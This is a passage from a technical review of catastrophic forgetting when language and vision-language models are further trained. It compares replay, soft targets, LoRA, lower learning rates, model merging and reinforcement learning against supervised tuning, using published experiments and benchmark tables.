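| Pythia | 2.8 billion | −1.74 | −9.18 |
| Phi-2 | 3 billion | −2.60 | −4.39 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | +2.15 | +0.43 |
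| Vicuna 1.5 | 7 billion | +0.98 | −2.04 |

On all five tests combined, five models got worse and four improved. The smallest Pythia fell from 32.6 to 24.8 and the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter version from 47.7 to 45.5, while Llama 2 rose from 64.4 to 66.2. Learning to process images therefore doesn't always make a model worse at language, and when it does, the loss is mostly in generation. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that larger models typically forget less. The Pythia results support this only up to a billion parameters, after which the loss in generation grows again.

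Models already instruction-tuned on text retained their language ability well. Srivastava and colleagues suggest this is because visual instructions resemble the text instructions these models were trained on, which again fits the idea that training on familiar data protects against forgetting. But the instruction-tuned Pythia also had less to lose, since it started at 33.8 percent on Lambada, against 49.0 for the ordinary version of the same size. It still scored lower after both had visual training.

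The plain recipe also includes some replay, since 40,688 of its 665,000 examples (about 6 percent) are conversations without any image. All nine models therefore trained with a little proxy replay, and some might have lost more without it.

Of the five methods the study lists for limiting the loss, one is the unmodified recipe, and the others are LoRA, soft targets, a combination of these two called mSGM, and rehearsal. Ordinary training sets the target probability of the correct token to 1 and that of every other token to 0. With soft targets, the correct token gets $1-\alpha$, and each of the other $N-1$ tokens in the vocabulary gets $\alpha/(N-1)$. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that this helps because the model does not have to drive the probability of every alternative to zero. They compared three of the methods on the smallest Pythia model.

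| Training of Pythia 160M | Language score | Visual score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.61 | 0 |
| LLaVA recipe | 24.78 | 5.29 |
| LoRA | 30.92 | 2.42 |
| mSGM | 29.93 | 3.36 |
| Soft targets, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 29.78 | 10.57 |

LoRA preserved the most language ability but learned less than half as much about images as the plain recipe. Soft targets preserved slightly less language ability than LoRA but doubled the visual score. The results were sensitive to $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the model kept almost all its language ability but learned hardly anything about images, and with 0.001 it did worse on both than with 0.01.

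Srivastava and colleagues summarise the benefit as a reduction of up to 15 percent in the loss of language performance, which is consistent with this table. The model lost 24 percent of its original language score with the plain recipe and 9 percent with soft targets, a difference of 15 percentage points. As a share of the plain recipe's loss, the reduction is larger, at nearly two thirds. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, soft targets raised the generation score by 8 points and the understanding score by 2 over the plain recipe, with almost the same visual accuracy.

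None of this involved keeping the original objective. Soft targets contain no old data, so their success suggests that replay is not the only way to protect a language model from forgetting.

In a different experiment, the researchers tested rehearsal by training a 410-million-parameter Pythia on the LLaVA data in four stages: general instructions, questions about pictures, reading text in pictures, and locating objects. They stored 1 percent of the examples from each earlier visual stage and mixed them into the next. Rehearsal alone hardly helped, leaving the language score 7.65 points below its starting value after the last stage, compared with 7.70 points with no protection. Adding rehearsal to mSGM reduced the drop from 6.32 points to 2.77. Soft targets, the best method in a single round of training, did worse here than no protection, with a drop of 10.90 points.

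With the stages in two other orders, scores ended 26.6 and 18.2 points lower after unprotected training, and 4.7 and 5.1 points lower after training with mSGM and rehearsal.

The poor result for rehearsal alone is weak evidence against keeping the original objective, because the rehearsal data included none of Pythia's pre-training text. Srivastava and colleagues left that text out deliberately, since the pre-training data of many language models are unavailable. They replayed examples from earlier visual tasks and measured whether the model could still handle language.

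### Adding text to image and speech training

A fairer test compares the new training with and without added text. *VILA* includes this comparison. The researchers wanted to use Llama 2's pre-training text but noted that such collections are usually proprietary. Instead, they added a million text-only instructions from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks, to the final visual instruction tuning. For the version trained on whole web pages, the MMLU score rose from 40.7 to 51.4 percent.

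The fair baseline for that result is Llama 2 tuned only on the text instructions, which scored 51.2 percent, rather than the original 46.0 percent, because FLAN teaches a model to answer exam questions. The multimodal model was therefore level with a text-only model trained on the same text. The average on the visual tests also rose, from 68.7 to 71.0, which *VILA* attributes to better instruction-following. But the text was added to the visual data, so the improved model had also trained on more examples.

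The French laboratory Kyutai built Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model, on its own text model, Helium, and still had Helium's pre-training data. *Moshi* (2024) describes training on 7 million hours of audio, with half of the million training steps spent on text from Helium's dataset "to prevent catastrophic forgetting". The developers used separate optimizer states for text and audio to keep the two kinds of update in balance. Of the language experiments in this section, this one most closely matches the definition of keeping the original objective, because it uses the same loss on the same data.

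Moshi's developers also trained a version without the text batches and put spoken questions to both models. The version trained with text answered 26.6 percent of Web Questions correctly, compared with 23.2 percent for the version without it. The scores were 62.3 and 61.3 percent on Llama Questions, and 22.8 and 18.3 percent on TriviaQA. The text model Helium, given the same questions in writing, scored 32.3, 75.0 and 56.4 percent. Replaying the original data in half of all training steps closed between 7 and 37 percent of the gap to Helium, depending on the benchmark.

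That is a modest gain, but part of the remaining gap may have other causes, since the later tuning used only conversational speech and Moshi struggled with long or unusually structured questions. *Moshi* also suggests that audio takes up parameters that would otherwise hold textual knowledge, which would be the same capacity limit that Marek and colleagues found with English and Spanish. Even the version without text batches was still trained on some text, because Moshi predicts a written transcript alongside its speech.

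Moshi's better-known figure is its MMLU score, which fell from Helium's 54.3 to 49.8 after audio pre-training. There is no matching score for the version trained without text batches, so the drop does not show how much replay helped. Newer speech models score higher, such as *MoST* (2026), which has partly separate experts for speech and text and scores 55.4. Better starting models may account for some of the difference.

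More recent work finds the same benefit in a language with little training data. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares Basque vision-language models trained on eight mixtures, each with and without text-only instructions, which made up 17 percent of the 173,000 examples in the larger sets. Adding the instructions reduced the drop in Basque text scores relative to the original language model and improved answers to Basque questions about images. As with *VILA*, the added text was instructions rather than the original corpus, so the experiment supports proxy replay.

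### Current practice

Developers now routinely include text, often without testing what it adds. *Youtu-VL* (2026) mixed in text from the later part of its language model's own pre-training, covering web pages, encyclopaedias, science and code, to preserve the model's basic language abilities. This replays original data, but only as one part of a training recipe, and there is no comparison run without the text.

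Other developers avoid the separate stage and train on text and images together from the start. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) compares models that all trained on 250 billion tokens of text, with between zero and 75 billion tokens of multimodal data added. Across six model sizes from 71 million to 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same regardless of the amount of multimodal data. *More Than Seeing* (2026) reports a similar result from pairs of runs that differ only in whether the model received the visual content. The paired runs had close averages on 15 text benchmarks at every model size.

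If learning about images inherently harmed language ability, these models should have done worse on language, and on average they did not. The losses in PaLM-E and in VILA's caption runs more likely occurred because training included almost no ordinary text. However, the models here learned from text and images together, so they never had to adapt to images after long training on text alone, and multimodal data made up less than a quarter of their tokens. The experiments therefore show that one network can hold both skills, but not that replay can preserve one of them in a model that has already been trained.

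Images can also be introduced partway through text pre-training. *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) found that a one-billion-parameter model did best on nearly all the visual tests when images were introduced after 80 percent of the text pre-training. This result concerns visual performance and doesn't establish that the model forgets less.

### Contrastive models

Contrastive models can easily keep their original objective in training because it needs only new images with captions. They are therefore a good test of whether the objective protects against forgetting by itself. In *C-CLIP*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model on eight captioned datasets one after another. Two contain everyday photographs, and the others include pets, AI-generated pictures, the Simpsons, paintings, clothing and sketches. After each dataset, the researchers measured the model's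 zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a large test of object recognition. Accuracy was 67.7 percent at the start.

Plain fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss lowered the model's score to 47.5 percent after the first dataset and 23.9 percent after the second. Both datasets contained ordinary photographs, so even training on fairly familiar images did little to prevent forgetting.

The researchers' method, also called C-CLIP, adds two things to the contrastive loss. It trains the model through LoRA and merges each finished addition into the weights at half strength. It also has a loss that ties the new model to the one from the previous stage. Let $z_i$ be the old model's vector for an image or caption in the batch, and $h_i$ the new model's vector for the same item after a small extra network has transformed it. With $N$ pairs in the batch there are $2N$ such items, and the added loss is

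$$L_{\text{CKC}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{2N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(h_i\cdot z_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot h_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i\cdot h_j/\tau)}\right].$$

The loss is small when each new vector is closer to its own old version than to those of other items. The extra network lets the new vectors change as long as they can still be matched to their old versions, which leaves the model room to learn.

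After training on all eight datasets, ImageNet accuracy was 60.3 percent, compared with 49.6 percent for the best of five earlier methods and 40.8 percent for EWC. The protection against forgetting only slightly reduced performance on the new data. On COCO, the second dataset, the correct caption ranked first in 43.0 percent of image-to-caption searches, compared with 43.3 percent for plain fine-tuning.

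LoRA did most of the work early on, but the link to the old model became more important as the datasets accumulated.

| Method | ImageNet after one dataset (%) | After two | After eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 62.2 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| LoRA with $L_{\text{CKC}}$ | 63.1 | 65.3 | 60.3 |

These results support the broad principle of keeping something from the old model in the loss. They also challenge the stricter version, which requires replaying old data, because C-CLIP replays no old images or captions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues did not test replaying general image-caption pairs, so it is unclear whether real data would have worked better than the old model's vectors.

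Yao, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the two on retinal images in *Continual Retinal Vision-Language Pre-training upon Incremental Imaging Modalities*. They trained a contrastive model on three kinds of image in turn: about 194,000 colour photographs with text, then 701,000 angiograms, which use a dye to show the blood vessels, then 184,000 cross-sectional scans. At each change of image type, they mixed a small store of earlier image-text pairs into the new training data. To choose the pairs, they blended each image vector with its text vector, clustered the results and took the examples nearest each cluster's centre.

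They combined this store with distillation, in which they trained the new model to reproduce the previous model's table of similarities between the images and texts in a batch. Where the previous model matched an image to the wrong text, they replaced that image's row in the table with the new model's values to avoid preserving the mistake.

The comparison below covers colour photographs, the first image type the model learned. It averages accuracy over two disease-classification datasets and three ways of using the model, one of them zero-shot.

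| Training on the two later image types | Accuracy on colour photographs (%) |
|---|---|
| Before it | 80.2 |
| No protection | 51.3 |
| Distillation only | 51.6 |
| Stored examples only | 65.6 |
| Both | 72.3 |

This is among the clearest evidence for replay in a multimodal model. Replaying the stored examples recovered about half of what unprotected training lost, while distillation alone recovered almost nothing and helped only when combined with replay. That makes sense if the old model's similarities on angiograms and scans contain little information about colour photographs.

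Results differed greatly between kinds of test, which the averages don't show. On one of the two datasets, FIVES, zero-shot accuracy fell from 58.9 to 21.9 percent without protection. With a simpler form of rehearsal that stored randomly chosen examples, it fell to 26.1 percent, and with the full method to 45.9. When the researchers instead trained a simple classifier on the model's fixed features, accuracy fell from 82.6 to 57.4 percent without protection, but only to 73.5 with the random store. Replaying a few examples apparently preserved much of what the model could detect in an image, but much less of its ability to match images with their descriptions.

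Rehearsal also helped with the new material. Just after the second stage, zero-shot accuracy on angiograms was 29.6 percent without protection, 49.4 percent with the random store and 49.8 percent with the full method. After a further stage of training on scans, the full method's accuracy on angiograms fell by about half, to 25.4 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for unprotected training. The store has a fixed size and holds an equal number of examples of each earlier image type, so adding a new type leaves fewer examples of the others.

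## The case that the training recipe causes the forgetting

Some researchers argue that most forgetting is damage from updates much larger than the new task requires, and that a gentler training recipe prevents it without replaying any old data. They would change only the size of each step, how many weights can change, and what the developer does with the weights after training.

The earlier approximation of the damage, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\kappa(\delta)$, shows why this could work. If the weights move half as far to learn the new task, the damage is a quarter as large, provided the curvature $\kappa(\delta)$ is similar. The argument therefore holds only if good solutions to the new task exist close to the pre-trained weights and ordinary training goes past them.

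### Lowering the learning rate

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, provide the most direct evidence from vision-language models. They turned ImageNet photographs into questions with four possible labels, drawing the wrong ones from those CLIP rated most similar to the picture. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on these questions for one pass, or about 80,000 steps. Before training, the model answered 80.1 percent correctly.

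The researchers varied which part of the model they trained and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They then tested the model on other images, using both the same kind of question, on subjects such as flowers and cars, and new kinds of question from two general benchmarks.

| Part trained | Learning rate | ImageNet questions (%) | Familiar questions, new images (change in points) | New questions, new images (change in points) |
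|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | $10^{-5}$ | 91.56 | −16.56 | −33.64 |
| Language model | $10^{-6}$ | 91.37 | +1.06 | −1.51 |
| Language model, LoRA | $10^{-4}$ | 91.08 | +0.46 | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder | $10^{-5}$ | 91.08 | −9.90 | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder | $10^{-6}$ | 90.96 | −1.36 | +0.49 |
| Connecting layer | $10^{-5}$ | 89.68 | −0.64 | −0.26 |
| Connecting layer | $10^{-6}$ | 86.86 | +0.26 | +0.05 |

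The fourth column appears to be mislabeled. Li and colleagues label it as new questions about familiar images, but its gain of 1.06 points matches the rise from 86.80 to 87.87 percent that they report elsewhere for familiar questions about new images.

Reducing the language model's learning rate tenfold lowered the target-task score by 0.19 points but left the score on new questions about new images 32 points higher. At the higher rate, that second score fell from 61.8 percent to about 28 percent, not far above guessing among four options. LoRA gave similar protection at a learning rate a hundred times that of full training at the lower rate, so limiting which changes are possible can substitute for taking smaller steps. Training only the connecting layer also protected against forgetting, but the model learned less.

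ImageNet might be an easy case, because a model that already answers 80 percent of the questions doesn't need to change much. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two specialised sets of images. On microscope pictures of white blood cells, accuracy rose from 18.2 percent, close to guessing among six options, to 84.3 percent, while the score on new questions about new images fell by 0.6 points. On video frames from pituitary surgery, where the model had to name the instrument, accuracy doubled from 25.6 to 51.3 percent and the general score fell by 0.3. The low rate also worked for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost nothing on the general tests. It worked somewhat less well for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which lost 3.7 points.

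All of these tests are multiple choice and may miss part of the damage, because training on the LLaVA recipe harmed text generation much more than understanding. Even on multiple-choice tests, the low learning rate failed to prevent a loss in one case. When Li and colleagues asked new questions about ImageNet pictures, such as where an animal lives, accuracy fell from 53.4 to 43.0 percent. They attribute this to a habit of answering with the name of the object, and they reduced it by mixing in general instruction data, a form of proxy replay.

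The researchers also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on five fields in turn: remote sensing, medicine, driving, science and finance. With ordinary LoRA training, accuracy in remote sensing fell from 80.7 percent just after the model had learned it to 26.8 percent after the other four fields. With simple full training, it rose from 77.1 to 79.1 percent. Final accuracy with full training averaged 66.9 percent across the five fields without replay and 67.2 percent with replay of examples from earlier fields. Replay was therefore almost unnecessary for retaining these five tasks, but the experiment did not measure whether the model kept its general abilities.

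### Choosing settings by what the model retains

Developers usually pick the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue from text-only experiments that this habit accounts for much of the forgetting that other researchers report. They suggest choosing the settings that maximise

$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{old}},$$

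where $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is the change in accuracy on the new task and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ is the average change on earlier abilities, usually negative. They measured nine such abilities, including programming, mathematics, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests.

In one comparison, the language model Qwen2.5-7B was trained to call software tools. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on this new task than the best-scoring run, but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. On chemistry questions, choosing settings by $U$ gave a gain of 34.6 points and a loss of 1.4. Choosing them by the new task alone raised the gain by 2.2 points and the loss by 7.1.

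The trade-off remained on some tasks even with better settings. When the model was trained to answer questions from the American bar examination, the settings with the best value of $U$ produced a gain of 23.3 points and a loss of 9.9. Keeping the loss below 3 points reduced the gain to 7.3. A third pass through the data at a low learning rate did not fully match the gains from two passes at a higher rate.

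Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of forgetting that would not require testing old skills. They measured how far the weights had moved in three ways, but found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. This is evidence against the simplest version of the recipe argument, in which distance alone causes forgetting. It fits the approximation above, in which direction also matters. A lower learning rate may help partly by moving the weights in a different direction.

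Choosing settings this way requires tests of the earlier skills, much as replay requires old data, but a few tests can be enough. Joshi and colleagues used the chemistry task to select three of the nine abilities. When they chose settings for the other two tasks using only those three, they arrived at the same choices as with all nine.

### Repeated updates to a contrastive model

A recipe that works for one round of training may fail over many rounds. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (Roth, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) introduces FoMo-in-Flux, a benchmark that tests CLIP models over a long series of updates. It contains 63 datasets with more than 2.5 million examples, including birds, traffic signs, medical images and sketches. The model trains on 41 of them, and the other 22 measure how much of its zero-shot ability it has kept.

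In the main experiments, a CLIP model with 150 million parameters went through 20 updates. Every method had the same computing budget, measured as

$$\text{cost} = \text{arithmetic operations} \times \frac{\text{peak memory of the method}}{\text{peak memory of full training}}.$$

A method that needs less memory or arithmetic can take more training steps. Storage was unlimited, and by default each update drew about a third of its examples from the new data, a third from earlier updates and a third from general image-caption pairs like those used in pre-training. All the methods therefore used replay with the original contrastive loss, so the experiment shows what the training recipe adds to that combination.

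Full training learned the most about the new subjects but lost significant zero-shot accuracy, despite the replay. LoRA forgot less but also learned less. Training only the normalisation or bias terms preserved zero-shot accuracy but taught the model almost nothing. EWC also kept the old skills but learned the new ones less well, and its extra computation and memory put it at a disadvantage under this budget. Synaptic intelligence, another method that penalises changes to important weights, was no better than plain training.

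These results are less favourable to LoRA than those of Li and colleagues, who found almost no loss on the target task. The difference may come from how much each model had to learn, since theirs learned one kind of question, whereas the CLIP model had to learn from 41 varied datasets in small instalments.

Roth and colleagues also found that lower learning rates limited what the model learned, while higher ones caused more forgetting, especially early in the series of updates. They used a rate of $10^{-5}$, which they chose by scaling down the original pre-training rate for their smaller batches and rounding the result. Reducing the peak rate from one update to the next helped. Ordinarily, the learning rate rises to the same peak at the start of each update. Roth and colleagues instead set each new peak to the value the rate would have reached if one long schedule had covered all the updates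 so far. With a schedule that declines as the inverse square root of the number of steps, the model learned nearly as much as it did with the same peak each time and retained much more. A cosine schedule declined too quickly and severely reduced learning.

The temperature $\tau$ in the contrastive loss also affected forgetting. The pre-trained models had all ended with $\tau$ at 0.01. Restarting at 0.1 lowered zero-shot accuracy by about 20 percent, although $\tau$ could change during training. Continuing with the same loss formula can therefore still cause considerable forgetting if the developer resets the temperature.

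### Model merging

The best balance in FoMo-in-Flux came from merging the weights before and after each update. The most natural version trains the merged model $\theta_{t-1}$ on the next batch of data to obtain $\theta'_t$, then computes

$$\theta_t = w\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-w)\,\theta'_t.$$

Roth and colleagues set $w$ to 0.85, 0.9 or 0.95, so the model kept only 5 to 15 percent of each update's change to the weights. Zero-shot accuracy rose during the first updates and stayed slightly above its starting value to the end. The model also learned a lot about the new subjects, though less than with plain training. Merged models improved steadily with more computation, while in plain training the additional forgetting soon outweighed the additional learning.

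The quadratic approximation gives a reason for this. Suppose that both losses are quadratic and that fine-tuning moves the model from a minimum of the old loss to a minimum of the new one. A model moved only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way then has $\alpha^2$ of the increase in the old loss and $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the decrease in the new loss. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it gets 75 percent of the decrease in the new loss with 25 percent of the increase in the old one.

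The earlier example with two weights also shows the limit of merging, which can only choose a point on the line between two models. Training on the new loss alone ended at $(0.5, 0.5)$. Averaging this with the starting point gives $(0.25, 0.25)$, where the new loss is 0.125 and the old loss is 0.316. Replay can lead training to a better solution away from that line. With $\lambda = 10$, it reached almost the same new loss, 0.124, with an old loss of only 0.012.

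*MergeTune* is designed to overcome this limit after fine-tuning. It continues training the adjustable parts of a fine-tuned CLIP model, such as its learned prompts, to find a solution connected to both the original and the fine-tuned model by paths of low loss. Measuring loss along the path to the original model would normally require pre-training data, so the method uses a second-order approximation of the old loss. When applied to CoOp, which learns the wording of CLIP's prompts as vectors, it raised the harmonic mean of accuracy on trained and untrained categories by 5.6 percent. This shows that some lost performance can be recovered without large-scale replay, at least when only a small part of the model has changed.

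### Model size

Roth and colleagues also gave CLIP models of different sizes the same number of training steps.

| CLIP model | Parameters | New subjects (change in points) | Zero-shot accuracy on held-out datasets (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | +9.0 | −3.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | +9.4 | +0.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 986 million | +10.1 | −1.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | 1.37 billion | +9.8 | −0.05 |

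The three larger models learned at least as much as the smallest one and kept more of their earlier ability. But retention didn't improve steadily with size, since the model with 428 million parameters retained more than either of the two larger ones. The larger models also used more computation, because all the models trained for the same number of steps. The results are consistent with spare capacity reducing forgetting, but they don't give developers a rule for predicting it.

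### Reinforcement learning and supervised tuning

The experiments so far train a model to reproduce given answers or to match given captions. With given answers, this is called supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The most common method in these comparisons is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It samples several answers to each question and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

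$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. A positive weight raises the probability of an answer and a negative one lowers it.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained the model on seven visual question-answering tasks one after another, without replay. Afterwards, they also tested it on MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

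| Training | Final average on seven tasks (%) | Average forgetting (points) | MMMU (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | | 52.1 | 47.5 |
| Supervised, one task at a time | 54.0 | 10.4 | 40.1 | 30.6 |
| GRPO, one task at a time | 60.0 | 2.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 |
| Supervised, all tasks together | 62.9 | | 47.8 | 33.2 |

With reinforcement learning, the model retained both the new tasks and its general skills. With supervised training, it lost general skills even when it learned all seven tasks together, so learning them one after another was not the only problem.

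Part of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning in the experiments of Lai and colleagues could come from its smaller learning rate. They used $10^{-5}$ for supervised training and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning. When Li and colleagues tested the same two rates on a smaller model of the same family, forgetting was severe at the higher rate and negligible at the lower one. Lai and colleagues also used different batch sizes, 24 for supervised training and 512 for reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, also learned much less on questions about medical pathology images, one of the tasks, where it reached 41.3 percent against 62.2 percent for supervised training.

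*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) varies the learning rate and length of training for both GRPO and supervised training, using Qwen2.5-VL and the small images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. GRPO caused little forgetting at any setting, while forgetting under supervised training depended strongly on the settings. High learning rates improved supervised accuracy on the target data but caused catastrophic forgetting elsewhere. Reinforcement learning thus does seem to have an advantage, largely because it tolerates settings that would cause catastrophic forgetting under supervised training.

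### Why reinforcement learning might forget less

Removing the KL penalty that GRPO often includes makes little difference to retention, even though the penalty would be an obvious explanation for it. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the final average on the seven tasks fell from 60.0 to 59.5 percent without the penalty, although training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found forgetting of 20.0 points with the penalty and 22.9 without it when a model learned new image categories in stages. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, which was 4 to 5 points, and both figures are too large to support the claim that reinforcement learning alone prevents forgetting.

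Lai and colleagues propose another explanation. They measure the risk that an update $g$ poses to earlier tasks as $\mathcal{R}(g) = g^\top F g$, where the matrix $F$ records how sensitive the model's answers on those tasks are to each direction of change. They then derive the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})\right] \approx \operatorname{Var}(r)\,\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{supervised}}).$$

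For rewards between 0 and 1, the variance is at most one quarter, so updates from reinforcement learning should on average carry at most a quarter of the risk. But the derivation weights each answer by its reward minus a baseline, while GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the variance unless all the answers in a group receive the same reward. The learning rates matter more in this framework because the risk grows with the square of the step size, so a tenfold difference in the rate changes the risk of a step a hundredfold.

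A third explanation is that the model trains on its own current answers (on-policy training). The model is already fairly likely to produce these answers, so learning from them may change it less. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports this with experiments on text-only models. Supervised training on answers that the original model generated once before training still caused severe forgetting. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data left little or no forgetting, and target scores were at least comparable to ordinary supervised training.

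Joshi and colleagues challenge this explanation by revisiting the language model Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU, the case where *Retaining by Doing* found the most forgetting from supervised training. With different settings, ordinary supervised training matched GRPO on the new task, and the model kept essentially all of its earlier abilities. The researchers also compared supervised training with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model is given the correct answer and guides the model as it generates its own. With settings chosen by $U$, the two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use. On the bar examination, self-distillation gained 26.7 points on the new task and lost 5.4 on earlier abilities, both better than supervised training. On-policy training therefore isn't necessary for retention, but it can help when the new task is hard to learn without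 forgetting.

### Reinforcement learning on less familiar tasks

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons made retention too easy. Lai and colleagues used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so its pre-training data could have included similar material. Luo and colleagues assembled five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They checked that the correct answers were generally less predictable to the model than those in the older tasks, then trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on the new tasks in turn. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter version.

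| Training | Average just after learning each task (%) | Average after all five tasks (%) | Average on general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 59.5 |
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

GSPO is a later variant of GRPO. Both methods lost less than supervised training, but their losses of 11 and 14 points on the new tasks were still substantial, and general ability also declined. The pattern was similar in the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. The strong retention Lai and colleagues found therefore does not hold for every set of tasks.

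Luo and colleagues also explain why GRPO's KL penalty offers so little protection. It measures how much the model's answers change on the new task, whereas forgetting depends on how much they change on the old ones. If $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on old-task questions, following answers written by the old model, they prove that

$$\text{fall in old-task reward} \;\le\; B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}},$$

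where $B$ is the range of possible rewards and $H$ the maximum length of an answer in tokens. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0001 limits the fall to 0.1. A small divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar.

The researchers' own method, CPO, needs no old data. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and penalises further changes to them during later tasks. This reduced the fall on the new tasks to 2.4 points, and general scores ended above those of the original model. When the researchers protected the same number of randomly chosen weights, the final average was only 56.2 percent, about the same as for GSPO alone. CPO's success therefore depended on choosing the right weights, not just on limiting how much the weights could change.

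### The cost of small steps

The main objection to relying on a low learning rate is that it slows training. When steps are already small, shrinking them further barely changes the path the weights take, so the model needs proportionally more steps to reach the same point. If $\eta$ is the learning rate and $N$ is the number of steps needed to reach a target loss, $\eta N$ is roughly constant, so training at a tenth of the learning rate takes about ten times as many steps.

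Marek and colleagues confirmed this in text-only models with 6 million parameters. They pre-trained the models to the same loss on English, then trained them on Spanish at different learning rates until all had reached the same Spanish loss. Lower rates reduced forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, lowering it further only prolonged training, and some forgetting remained, as in the example with two weights.

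Replay changed this trade-off. Marek and colleagues mixed English text into the same batches as the Spanish and trained with the ordinary next-token loss. They could then use a high learning rate and reach the target much sooner, without the forgetting that this rate otherwise caused. They measured the speedup in actual running time, which includes the time spent processing the replayed text.

Li and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because they trained at both learning rates for 80,000 steps, which was evidently enough for the lower rate to catch up. They also found little difference in target accuracy when they used only 0.25 percent of the data (82.0 percent at the lower rate and 81.8 at the higher), but neither model had improved much on its original 80.1 percent. When a task requires a lot of new learning, as most continued pre-training does, the slower learning at a low rate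 should matter more.

LoRA does not reliably prevent forgetting either. Marek and colleagues trained a language model with 205 million parameters on mathematics and found that LoRA learned less than full training and forgot more. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for every method, whereas Li and colleagues used $10^{-4}$ for LoRA, so the difference between their results may partly reflect these settings. In Marek and colleagues' experiment, adding a replay loss at the same learning rate led to far less forgetting than LoRA.

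## The case for keeping old and new skills in separate weights

With replay or a gentler training recipe, the old and new tasks still share weights. Some researchers argue that the tasks will keep interfering with each other as long as this is true. They propose freezing the old weights and training separate weights for the new task.

In the example with two weights, no values of $x$ and $y$ suited both tasks when the old task needed the two weights equally. Suppose the developer freezes both at zero and adds a third weight $z$ that doesn't affect the old loss, so that the new loss becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}(x + y + z - 1)^2$. Training then changes only $z$, ends at $z = 1$, and leaves both losses at zero, without using any old data. But this works only if $z$ alone can solve the new task. In a real network, the new weights have to use features that the frozen weights compute, and those features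 may lack something the new task needs.

### A robot model that forgot despite replay

*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) bases its case on a preliminary experiment. Two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B, were trained to control robots and tested during training on four benchmarks of general visual ability. POPE tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in a picture, ScienceQA consists of school science questions, and SEED-Bench and MME cover a range of perception and reasoning. After training on robot data alone, Qwen3-VL-4B's POPE score fell from 88.87 to 0.04 percent. Guessing on POPE's yes-or-no questions would score about 50 percent, so the model may have stopped giving usable answers rather than stopped recognising objects.

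Yu and colleagues then mixed general questions about images into the robot data at a one-to-one ratio, but benchmark scores still fell steeply. They plot this decline without stating the final scores, and conclude that mixing "merely mitigates the symptoms".

The result shows that an equal mix does not guarantee retention, but it is weak evidence against replay in general. Equal amounts of data do not give the two losses equal influence, and the paper does not report the loss weights for the mixed run. It also does not identify the general questions, which may have differed greatly from Qwen's training data.

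The learning rate is another possible cause. Yu and colleagues list no separate settings for the preliminary experiment, but they trained their main models for 40,000 steps of 256 examples at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which caused severe forgetting in Li and colleagues' experiments. They report no mixed run with a lower learning rate or a different ratio.

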